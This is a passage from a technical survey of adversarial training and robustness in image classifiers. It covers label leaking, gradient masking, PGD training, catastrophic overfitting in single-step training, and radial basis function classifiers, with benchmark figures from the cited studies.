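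With a two-class linear unit, the attacker subtracts ε·sign(w) from the image if the true label is 1 and adds it if the label is −1. A network that detects this pattern and its sign can classify the image without using the digit. In a deep network the gradient varies from image to image, so the pattern is more complicated, but single-step perturbations are still regular enough to learn.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with the obvious remedy of building the perturbation without the true label, for example from the network's own prediction. Over a range of small perturbations, the FGSM step slightly lowered the trained network's loss, making images easier to classify. The paper calls this a natural result of training on single-step examples.

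If a model is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, the attack must be weak. The perturbation budget allows the attacker to leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation cannot exceed clean accuracy.

### Gradient masking

Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet network remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks. Tramèr and colleagues explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). The training loss at FGSM examples can fall because the network has become robust, or because FGSM has stopped finding the worst perturbation. In the second case,

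loss at the FGSM example ≪ largest loss within ε of x

and they called this solution a degenerate global minimum. Nothing in the objective discourages it, since the objective contains only the left-hand side.

To reach such a minimum, the network has to curve its loss surface so that the slope at the image no longer predicts the loss further away. For example, suppose an attack can change a pixel by up to 8/255. Within 1/255 of the pixel's original value, the loss rises slightly as the pixel gets darker. Beyond that, it rises steeply as the pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses the slope at the original value, so it darkens the pixel by 8/255 and fails to fool the network, although brightening the pixel would have worked.

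Tramèr and colleagues exposed the weakness with two attacks that need little compute. The first transfers FGSM examples from another network, whose gradients the training has not distorted. The second, R+FGSM, takes a small random step before computing the gradient and spends the rest of the budget on an FGSM step. In the single-pixel example, a random step of 4/255 towards brighter values moves the attacker out of the misleading region to a point where the gradient has the right direction, and the second step of 4/255 follows it. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the robustness gained from single-step training came mainly from gradient masking.

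*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) compared the average loss under FGSM with the average loss under PGD on CIFAR-10. Late in FGSM training of the convolutional network WideResNet-28-10, the loss under PGD at 8/255 was much higher than the loss under FGSM. When the network was trained on PGD examples instead, the two losses stayed close throughout.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy, which takes some of the adversarial training examples from other, already trained networks. Because these examples don't depend on the network being trained, it cannot weaken them by distorting its own loss surface. As *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) points out, the method relies on transfer between models, which had led Goodfellow and colleagues to the linear explanation. Averaging the predictions of many networks helps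 much less. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve maxout networks, its error was 91.1%, and even an attack aimed at only one member caused an error of 87.9%.

On ImageNet, networks trained with the ensemble method resisted single-step and multi-step examples transferred from networks not used in the training. This is useful protection against a black-box attacker, but it does not establish robustness against an attacker who can compute the network's own gradients.

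### Multi-step training

The other remedy is a stronger attack during training. In 2017, Madry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

minimize over the weights: the average over the training images of [the largest loss within ε of the image]

The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part the defender's. FGSM is a crude solution to the inner problem. Madry and colleagues used PGD, which starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

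x ← project(x + a·sign(gradient of the loss at x))

where a is a small step size and "project" moves any pixel that has gone beyond ε back to the limit. With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel that PGD has raised by 7/255 would go to 9/255 and is cut back to 8/255. If the gradient there has changed sign, the next step lowers it to 6/255. FGSM never gets a second look at the gradient, so a misleading slope at the original image decides the outcome.

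Madry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no other gradient-based attack should do much better. Their evidence, as Durgule (2026) summarizes it in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, was that runs from many random starting points reached similarly high losses. This suggests that PGD comes close to the maximum loss but doesn't prove it, since every run could miss a rare point with a higher loss.

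Solving the inner problem well also removes the earlier concern about treating the perturbation as fixed. By Danskin's theorem, if the attacker has found the single worst perturbation, the gradient computed with that perturbation held fixed is the gradient of the worst-case loss. FGSM may find a perturbation far from the worst one, and the update can then lower the loss at that perturbation while the loss rises at others.

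PGD training takes more computation than FGSM training because each PGD step requires a round of backpropagation. Ten steps plus the weight update take eleven rounds, compared with two for FGSM. Kurakin and colleagues had tried multi-step training on ImageNet without success, and Madry and colleagues worked only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports the first use of PGD training on ImageNet, on 53 machines with a combined batch of 1,600 images.

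Multi-step training has its own problem, robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images falls late in training while it keeps rising on the training images. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data, and its robust test accuracy peaked at the 108th. They suggest that the network first learns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks, and later drops them because they raise the score of the wrong class. Stopping early helps, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found on MNIST in 2014. Robust overfitting is gradual, whereas the catastrophic overfitting of single-step training can quickly destroy robustness.

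### Standing in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, evaluates defenses with AutoAttack, so its figures are comparable. The table gives some of its results for CIFAR-10 as of April 2026. The attacker knows the network's weights and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training, Madry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
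| Adversarial training with a modified loss (2024), no extra images | 85.31% | 57.09% |
| The same method with 20 million generated images | 92.16% | 67.73% |
| Largest network in the top ten, with 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best standardized robust accuracy is 73.71%, from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June 2026. The networks in the table's third and fourth rows are similar in size, so the generated images probably account for most of the ten-point difference between them. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and fewer examples of each, the best figure on RobustBench is 42.66% at the same budget.

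Higher figures exist, but they either have not held up or have not yet been tested with an independent attack. MeanSparse adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a tailored attack using BPDA lowered this to 73.10%, below the original network's score. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a randomized network trained without adversarial examples. The method's designers ran that test themselves, averaging the attack's gradients over 20 random draws. The diffusion purifier DiffPure did much better in its designers' tests than in later ones.

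Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on photographs, although it raised clean accuracy on MNIST. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. The adversarially trained models lost an average of 7.6 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 loss falls to 14.0 points when only exact design matches are compared.

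### FGSM results as evidence about linearity

If a linear two-class model resists FGSM at a given ε, it resists every perturbation of size ε or smaller. For other models, whether this holds depends on how close to linear the loss is, and training on FGSM examples can change that. Adversarial training could have made the loss of Goodfellow and colleagues' network flatter around the digits, which would make the network robust, or more curved, which would weaken FGSM without making the network robust. Testing with FGSM alone cannot show which of these happened.

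If PGD reaches a much higher loss than FGSM, the loss surface bends within the perturbation budget. If the gap is small, one gradient predicts the loss well. The gap is small in PGD-trained networks, which shows that a network can be both robust and nearly linear around an image. A nearly linear function is vulnerable when its slope is steep relative to the margin. This agrees with Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that a deep network can stay almost constant around each training point, but it does not fit their claim that networks are "too linear, rather than too nonlinear".

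*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, a 2019 method listed on RobustBench, provides more direct evidence. It trains the loss to be more linear around each image and reaches a robust accuracy of 52.84%, compared with 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' network. The networks also differ in size and training details, so the gain is not all due to linearity, but the extra linearity evidently did not make the network easier to fool.

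## Sudden loss of robustness in single-step training

A network trained on FGSM examples often resists PGD for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then loses nearly all of that resistance within one epoch. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it explains why earlier attempts at FGSM training had failed.

### What happens during the collapse

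Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a ResNet-18 during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Until about the 23rd epoch, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step found nearly the worst perturbation. Then accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

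The loss of robustness does not show up in clean accuracy either. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a similar network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%.

Unlike robust overfitting, the collapse destroys robust accuracy on the training images too.

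### Random starts

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training can avoid the collapse if each perturbation starts from a random point within the budget. For each image, their procedure is:

1. Draw a starting change for every pixel at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the altered image and move every pixel by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Cut back any change larger than ε, and update the weights on the result.

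With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, a pixel's perturbation that starts at +5/255 and steps down ends at −5/255. If it steps up, it reaches 15/255 and is cut back to 8/255. The table gives Wong and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Their PGD attack took 50 steps from each of ten random starts.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
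| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD, same fast training recipe | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |
| Seven-step PGD, Madry and colleagues | 87.30% | 45.80% | 4,966 |

Wong and colleagues concluded that their FGSM training method was as effective as PGD training. Its accuracy matches the figure Madry and colleagues reported, but that figure came from a different network under a weaker attack. When both methods use the same fast recipe, a short run with a varying learning rate and low-precision arithmetic, PGD training is 4.6 points more robust. The recipe also accounts for most of the time saved, cutting PGD training from 4,966 minutes to 69. Switching to FGSM cuts that to 12.

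The robustness from single-step training is real. For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues used an exact solver that checks every perturbation within the budget. At ε = 0.1, it verified 96.8% of test digits as robust for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one.

They thought random starts work by exposing the network to perturbations of every size within the budget. Tramèr and colleagues' earlier random step changed each pixel by either 0 or the full ε. A step of 2ε has a similar limitation because it moves a pixel to the limit from any starting point, which would explain the 0.00% at 16/255.

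Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by training on PGD examples in which every pixel was changed by either +8/255 or −8/255. Accuracy under PGD was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the network did not need to be trained on changes between those two values.

They argued instead that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. For a step α between 0 and 2ε, the average squared change per pixel is

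ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With α = 1.25ε this is 0.79ε², so a budget of 8/255 produces a typical change of about 7.1/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length, so a shorter perturbation makes the single gradient more reliable. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.35% under PGD, compared with 45.60% with a random start and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. (They stopped all three runs early.)

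A slightly shorter perturbation can only shift the problem to larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, plain FGSM training worked up to a budget of 6/255, and random starts extended this to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was 0%.

### Gradient alignment

Since FGSM relies on the gradient of the loss staying the same throughout the budget, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much its direction changes. If g(x) is the gradient of the loss at x and η is a random perturbation within the budget, the gradient alignment is the average of

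cos(g(x), g(x + η)) = g(x)·g(x + η) / (|g(x)|·|g(x + η)|)

The cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the ResNet-18, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the epoch in which robustness collapsed. The loss had become so curved that the gradient at the image was almost useless for predicting the gradient nearby.

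They produced the same collapse at 10/255 in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, so depth is not necessary for it. One filter had become a Laplace filter, which detects edges by comparing a pixel with its neighbours and strongly amplifies noise. On clean images its rectified units were mostly off, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on, so the gradient passed through different units. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

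Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the FGSM training loss:

λ·(1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η)))

The table gives accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs without early stopping.

| Training | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with random start | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| Two-step PGD | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Two-step PGD with GradAlign | 47.76% | 29.80% |
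| Ten-step PGD | 50.04% | 33.24% |

GradAlign helps only when training would otherwise collapse. At 8/255, two-step PGD did slightly better without it. At 16/255, two-step PGD collapsed in some runs, and GradAlign prevented this. GradAlign also makes FGSM training about three times slower, because its penalty requires differentiating a gradient. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy with GradAlign fell to 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of random-start training by a similar amount, so GradAlign's advantage does not seem to come from gradient masking.

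The ImageNet results fit this diagnosis less well. At 6/255, random-start training collapsed after three epochs and ended with 0.1% accuracy under PGD, while plain FGSM training ended with 20.6%. If random starts help by shortening the perturbation, they should not have done worse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not repeat the ImageNet runs, so the result may be due to chance variation in a single run.

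Noise also seems able to replace the alignment penalty. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first simplified GradAlign by aligning the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then dropped the alignment, kept only the random noise on the image, and report that this still prevented the collapse.

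A related method, N-FGSM, uses larger noise than Wong and colleagues did and does not clip the perturbation back to the budget. Noise of up to ε on each pixel followed by a full step of ε gives an average squared change of about 4ε²/3 per pixel, compared with ε² for FGSM, so the perturbation is longer. Shortening the perturbation therefore cannot be the only way that noise helps. Noise may also make the loss closer to linear by training the network to give the right label all around the image, but that would need measuring.

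### Curvature and local-linearity penalties

Other researchers penalized nonlinearity as an alternative to adversarial training. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, introduced CURE, which penalizes the change in the gradient between the image and a nearby point:

λ·|g(x + δ) − g(x)|²

Andriushchenko and Flammarion set δ to the FGSM perturbation. The penalty is large when the loss curves sharply in that direction. CURE reached 36.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

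Local linearity regularization, the method of *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measures the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget:

γ = the largest value of |J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ·g(x)|

where J is the loss. By this definition, for every δ within the budget,

J(x + δ) ≤ J(x) + |δ·g(x)| + γ

The method uses a few gradient steps to search for the δ that gives γ, and penalizes both γ and |δ·g(x)| at that point. With two steps, it reached 44.5% accuracy under a stronger attack than the one used to test CURE, but with a larger network. Training was five times faster than ordinary adversarial training.

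These results seem to contradict the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, which is why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called their finding "somewhat surprising."

### Slope and straightness

A function's steepness and its straightness are different properties, and distinguishing them resolves the contradiction. An example is an image's margin (the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes), measured along the FGSM direction from a starting value of 1.

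| Shape of the margin | Margin at ε/2 | Margin at ε | FGSM at ε | Smaller step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep straight line | 0 | −1 | Fools the network | Reaches the boundary at ε/2 |
| Gentle straight line | 0.9 | 0.8 | Fails | Fails |
| Curve that dips and recovers | −1 | 2 | Fails | Fools the network at ε/2 |

The steep line represents the network in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument, the gentle line represents what adversarial training aims for, and the curve represents what catastrophic overfitting can produce. The network on the steep line is vulnerable, but because the line is straight, FGSM tests it accurately, so training on FGSM examples has to reduce the slope.

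GradAlign shows most clearly that local linearity is separate from robustness, because its penalty depends only on the direction of the gradient. In a two-class linear classifier, the gradient of the loss points the same way everywhere, so the penalty is zero however steep the classifier is, and minimizing it alone would not make the classifier more robust. The robustness in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments comes from training on FGSM examples, and GradAlign keeps those examples close to the worst case.

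CURE and local linearity regularization do discourage steepness, because they apply to the loss, which can bend even when the class scores are linear. In the earlier example with 784 pixels, FGSM moves the margin M from 4 to −5.8. The gradient of the logistic loss, which is proportional to 1/(1 + e^M), grows about 55-fold, from 0.018 to 0.997 of its maximum. If the weights were a tenth as large and the margin still 4, the gradient would grow only about 2.6-fold. Part of what these methods gain is therefore a gentler slope in the scores.

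Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared the penalties directly by adding each to FGSM training. At 8/255, all three prevented the collapse:

- A penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which targets the slope at the image, gave 46.69% under PGD.
- CURE gave 47.25%.
- GradAlign gave 47.58%.

At a perturbation size of 16/255, the slope penalty, which acts only at the training images, became unreliable. Its robust accuracy averaged 13.64% with a standard deviation of 11.2 points across runs, while CURE reached 25.38% and GradAlign 28.88%.

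### Newer accounts of the collapse

The loss of linearity describes what goes wrong but does not explain why training produces it. More recent work has examined individual training images, the perturbations, the step size and the weights as possible causes.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, studied abnormal adversarial examples, for which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. These examples account for the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw. Lin argues that training on them bends the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. With random starts and a perturbation size of 16/255, the network suddenly lost its robustness in the ninth epoch. Adding a penalty on the abnormal examples prevented this.

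In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the collapse to a backdoor, in which an attacker plants a pattern in the training data so that the network learns to give a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. They argue that FGSM perturbations carry a weak pattern for each class, and that the network learns to read the label from it through a separate pathway. Their random-start network at 16/255 ended with 76.62% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD.

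To test the idea, Zhao and colleagues added a term that favors perturbations that differ from the average for their class. The network did not collapse, and its final accuracy was 33.99% under a ten-step PGD attack. But in the collapsed network, the main features of the perturbations overlapped almost completely across classes. Any class pattern must therefore be a small part of the perturbation, and Zhao and colleagues partly allow for this by calling the pattern a weak trigger. Retraining a collapsed network on clean images helped only briefly. They also proposed penalizing weights that are far from their layer's average, which is consistent with the oversized Laplace filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network.

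In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) took a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255 and tested it with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy was low at 2/255 but high at 6/255. When the steps went in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and low at 6/255. The network had learned to classify correctly at certain distances along the FGSM direction but failed between them.

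Their method adapts the step to the curvature. The weight update already backpropagates through the attacked image, so extending it to the input gives a second gradient g′ almost for free. The ratio

v = sign(g)·g′ / |g|₁

compares the slope of the loss at the end of the step with its slope at the start. If the loss is a parabola along the step, it peaks at 1/(1 − v) times the step's length. A slope that has halved (v = 0.5) puts the peak at twice the step, and a slope that has reversed (v = −1) puts it at half the step. SORA uses a running average of v to set the largest step for the next batch, up to a fixed limit, and draws each pixel's step at random below it.

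The cosine between the two gradients also serves as an early warning of the collapse. In one FGSM run it began to fall at batch 3,775, while the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. Pan likewise found that the FGSM and PGD directions diverged over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. The bending therefore precedes the collapse, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion's diagnosis requires.

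Pan kept a running average of the network's weights during training. The averaged network kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD while the network itself collapsed. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss, so training does not correct the drift.

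Pan's remedy resets the weights to their average when PGD accuracy on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. Without the resets, the method, which also penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10. With them, none of four runs collapsed, though Pan notes that with so few runs the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%. In one run, raising the threshold to 10 points delayed the reset by an epoch, and the final accuracy under AutoAttack was 7.94% instead of 50.61%.

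The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with the standard deviation across runs where it is large. Pan took the other methods' figures from a benchmark that Pan co-wrote. Each run is evaluated at the checkpoint that did best on held-out images, so plain FGSM's accuracy is above zero.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
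| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% (± 3.77) |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% (± 5.33) | 21.42% | 16.33% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| N-AAER, which penalizes abnormal examples | 47.38% | 22.74% | 8.74% (± 11.65) |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

The penalty on abnormal examples does well on CIFAR-10, but its results on Tiny-ImageNet vary so much that some runs must have failed. Suppressing these examples is therefore not a reliable fix, at least with the benchmark's settings. N-FGSM performs nearly as well as GradAlign without any alignment penalty, which supports Niu and colleagues.

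Most of these accounts can be true together, since a network that fits the FGSM step at only a few distances will also have abnormal examples, misaligned gradients and unusual weights. They differ on whether the collapse helps the network in training. Lin, as well as Zhao and colleagues, hold that it does, because it gives the network an easier way to classify FGSM examples correctly. In Pan's account, the network gains almost nothing from the collapse and drifts into it.

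The doubling of FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured supports the view that training rewards the collapse. The change in loss that Pan measured may be small partly because of label smoothing, which gives some of the target probability to the wrong classes. In its usual form, at Pan's setting of 0.4 with ten classes, label smoothing keeps the loss above about 1.44, while random guessing gives 2.30. A 7.5% change in a loss of 2.0 is 0.15, or about a sixth of that range. Pan also found that resets do not fix plain FGSM training, because the drift there has a consistent direction and moves the average with it. The collapse may therefore still be rewarded in plain FGSM training, where Wong and colleagues first described it.

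## Radial basis function units and prototype classifiers

Adversarial training keeps the usual, nearly linear units and changes the training examples. If linearity makes networks vulnerable, a more direct remedy is to build them from units that are not linear. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues tried radial basis function (RBF) units.

### Confidence that fades with distance

For an input x and a stored centre μ, an RBF unit's response is

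exp(−(x − μ)ᵀB(x − μ))

where the matrix B sets how fast the response falls in each direction. (The formula printed in 2014 lacks the minus sign, so there the matrix has to supply it.) If B treats all directions alike, this becomes

exp(−b·|x − μ|²)

A radial basis function unit's response is 1 at its centre and drops towards 0 as the input moves away in any direction. A linear unit's response, w·x, keeps growing as the input moves along w, so a classifier built from linear units is often most confident about inputs far from its training data.

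Suppose every pixel of a 784-pixel digit differs by 0.1 from the centre for its class. The squared distance is 7.84, and with b = 0.065 the unit's response is 0.60. An attacker with ε = 0.25 can push every pixel away from the centre, which lowers the response to 0.002. Making the network confident in a wrong label is harder, because the image has to come close to another centre. If that centre differs from the digit by 1 at 100 pixels and by 0.1 at the other 684, the attacker can raise its unit's response only to 0.026, so the network can misclassify the digit, but only with very low confidence.

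Goodfellow and colleagues observed this pattern, which the linear explanation predicts, in 2014. They attacked an RBF network with no hidden layers on MNIST, using FGSM with ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean test digits. The maxout network's confidence in its mistakes had been 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune to adversarial examples", meaning that the networks had low confidence when fooled, not that they labeled the digits correctly.

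The RBF network's average confidence of 1.2% on its mistakes is possible only because it gives each class an independent probability. Ten softmax probabilities sum to 1, so the largest is at least 10%. Because the RBF network's confidence is so low when it is wrong, a simple threshold could reject most of its mistakes, but it might also reject some clean digits, on which the network's average confidence is 60.6%.

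The RBF network also made no errors on images of pure Gaussian noise, while a linear softmax classifier made errors on 59.8% of them. An error meant giving any digit a probability above 0.5. The RBF result follows almost directly from the formula, since the noise images lie at a squared distance of roughly 800 or more from any centre. The test is also easy to pass. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network to make no errors on such noise, but it failed once they added a single gradient step to the noise.

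FGSM is also a limited test of the confidence claim. It takes one step to raise the loss, and an attacker can raise the loss just by moving away from the right centre. A longer search aimed at a particular wrong centre would better test whether confident mistakes exist within the perturbation budget. The shallow network still showed some linear behaviour. When it and a linear softmax classifier both misclassified the maxout network's adversarial examples, they chose the same label 53.6% of the time.

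Goodfellow and colleagues described a tradeoff between linear and RBF units. A linear unit responds to every input in a certain direction, so it rarely misses an example of its class but often responds to inputs outside it. An RBF unit rarely responds to inputs outside its class but misses most variations of its pattern. For example, shifting a digit a few pixels sideways doesn't change which digit it is, but can move the image far from the unit's centre.

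Stacking layers might have overcome this, so they tried deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model with enough quadratic inhibition to resist adversarial perturbations had high training error. They concluded that models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb, and hoped that better optimization methods would make it possible to train more nonlinear models.

### RBF output layers with rejection

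One way around the training problem is to use RBF units only in the last layer. LeNet-5, a digit-reading network from 1998, already ended this way, but researchers later replaced its output layer with softmax, which is easier to train. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, returned to the older design. Two ordinary convolutional layers turn the image into ten features f(x), and each class k has a distance

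d_k(x) = |A_k·f(x) + b_k|

where A_k and b_k are learned and the bars stand for the sum of absolute values in their best version. The network chooses the class with the smallest distance, and rejects the input if even that distance exceeds a threshold. This resembles the Mahalanobis detector, except that the network learns its features and distances together.

For an image of class y, the training loss is

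d_y(x) + the sum over wrong classes j of max(0, λ − d_j(x))

The first term pulls the image towards its own class, and the second pushes it at least λ away from the others. The loss uses the distance itself instead of its exponential, so the gradient does not vanish for distant images. Without rejection, the network reached 99.22% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 99.06% for the same convolutional layers with softmax.

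Habib Zadeh and colleagues then set the threshold so that accuracy on clean digits, counting rejections as errors, was 98% or 95%. They attacked the first 100 test digits with standard software at its default settings, aiming at each of the nine wrong labels. The table gives the average number of wrong labels that two attacks reached per digit. The last column gives the typical change per pixel that L-BFGS, the kind of optimization used in 2013, made to reach a chosen label. "Noise" means Gaussian noise added to the training images.

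| Network | FGSM, labels reached | Iterated FGSM, labels reached | L-BFGS, change per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.80 | 1.03 | 0.049 |
| Softmax, noise | 2.18 | 1.16 | 0.075 |
| RBF, 98% threshold | 0.79 | 3.93 | 0.072 |
| RBF, 98% threshold, noise | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.116 |
| RBF, 95% threshold | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.063 |
| RBF, 95% threshold, noise | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.108 |

Without noise, iterated FGSM fooled the RBF network at the 98% threshold into more labels than it did the softmax network, although the perturbations were over three times larger (0.175 per pixel against 0.050). With noise and the stricter threshold, iterated FGSM almost never succeeded. L-BFGS still often succeeded, with perturbations about 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as for the matching softmax network.

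In the L-BFGS column, the average perturbation also fell at the tighter threshold, from 0.116 to 0.108 in the networks trained with noise. This is odd because tightening the threshold shrinks the set of images that the same network accepts, so the nearest accepted wrong image cannot get closer. Either L-BFGS missed closer examples at the looser threshold, or the average covers only the attacks that succeeded.

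Habib Zadeh and colleagues argue that many of the L-BFGS images had started to turn into the target digit, and that some might fool a person. If so, the change in the network's answer was partly justified. But only the network's last layer depends on distance. The convolutional layers before it use ordinary rectified linear units, which an attacker can exploit to move an image's features towards the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner had attacked kernel density detectors in this way.

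### Units that measure the largest difference

De Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, built every layer from nonlinear units and changed how they measure distance. His RBFI unit (the I stands for the infinity norm, the largest single difference) computes

exp(−max over i of (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²)

where w is the centre and uᵢ ≥ 0 sets how much input i matters. Only the input with the largest scaled difference counts at any moment, so many tiny changes cannot add up.

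The effect shows in how much a unit's output can change when every input moves by a small amount. For a rectified linear unit, the rate is the sum of its absolute weights, which is 39.2 in the earlier example with 784 inputs. For an ordinary RBF unit with the same scale u on every input, it is √(2/e)·u·√n, or about 24u for 784 inputs. For an RBFI unit it is √(2/e)·u, or 0.86u, however many inputs there are. (De Alfaro's printed formula for the RBFI unit gives the square of this value, apparently by mistake.)

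The units are hard to train because the exponential is almost flat away from the centre. De Alfaro therefore replaced its derivative during training with a "pseudoderivative" that shrinks more slowly. If z is the squared distance in the exponent, −e^(−z) becomes −1/√(1 + z). At z = 9, the size of the derivative rises from 0.0001 to 0.32. He also passed some of the maximum's gradient to inputs close to the largest one. A network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 86.35% accuracy on MNIST with true gradients and 96.79% with pseudogradients.

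The table compares networks of this size, trained without adversarial examples. The RBFI network alternates the units above with units that output 1 minus the same expression. All perturbations have ε = 0.3.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified linear | 98.62% | 1.98% | 0.06% | 67.40% | 79.36% |
| Sigmoid | 96.88% | 0.71% | 0.11% | 38.78% | 56.57% |
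| RBFI | 96.96% | 94.90% | 93.27% | 93.32% | 96.23% |

The PGD column shows that the attack was weak. It ran for 100 steps from each of 20 random starts and left the rectified network at 67.40% accuracy, but ten steps of iterated FGSM within the same budget left it at 0.06%. De Alfaro's version of PGD followed the raw gradient, with an optimizer choosing the step size, instead of moving every pixel by the sign of its gradient. He suggested that this mostly explores the pixels with the largest gradients. Because the attack missed about two-thirds of the errors on an easy target, its results are weak evidence of how robust a harder target is.

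Gradient masking is also likely, since he attributed the failure of FGSM to the gradient near a valid input giving little information about where adversarial examples lie. The true gradient is nearly zero away from the centres and the pseudogradient is deliberately wrong, and he did not say which one the attacks used. A thorough attacker would try both, and would also try transferring adversarial examples from a similar network.

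The structure may still provide some real protection. De Alfaro calculated an upper bound of 43.7 on the whole network's sensitivity. If the calculation used the printed formula, the correct bound is its square root, about 6.6. A digit with the largest possible margin of 1 would then keep its label under any change of up to 1/(2 × 6.6), or 0.076 per pixel, about a quarter of the budget he tested.

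### RBF filters on image patches

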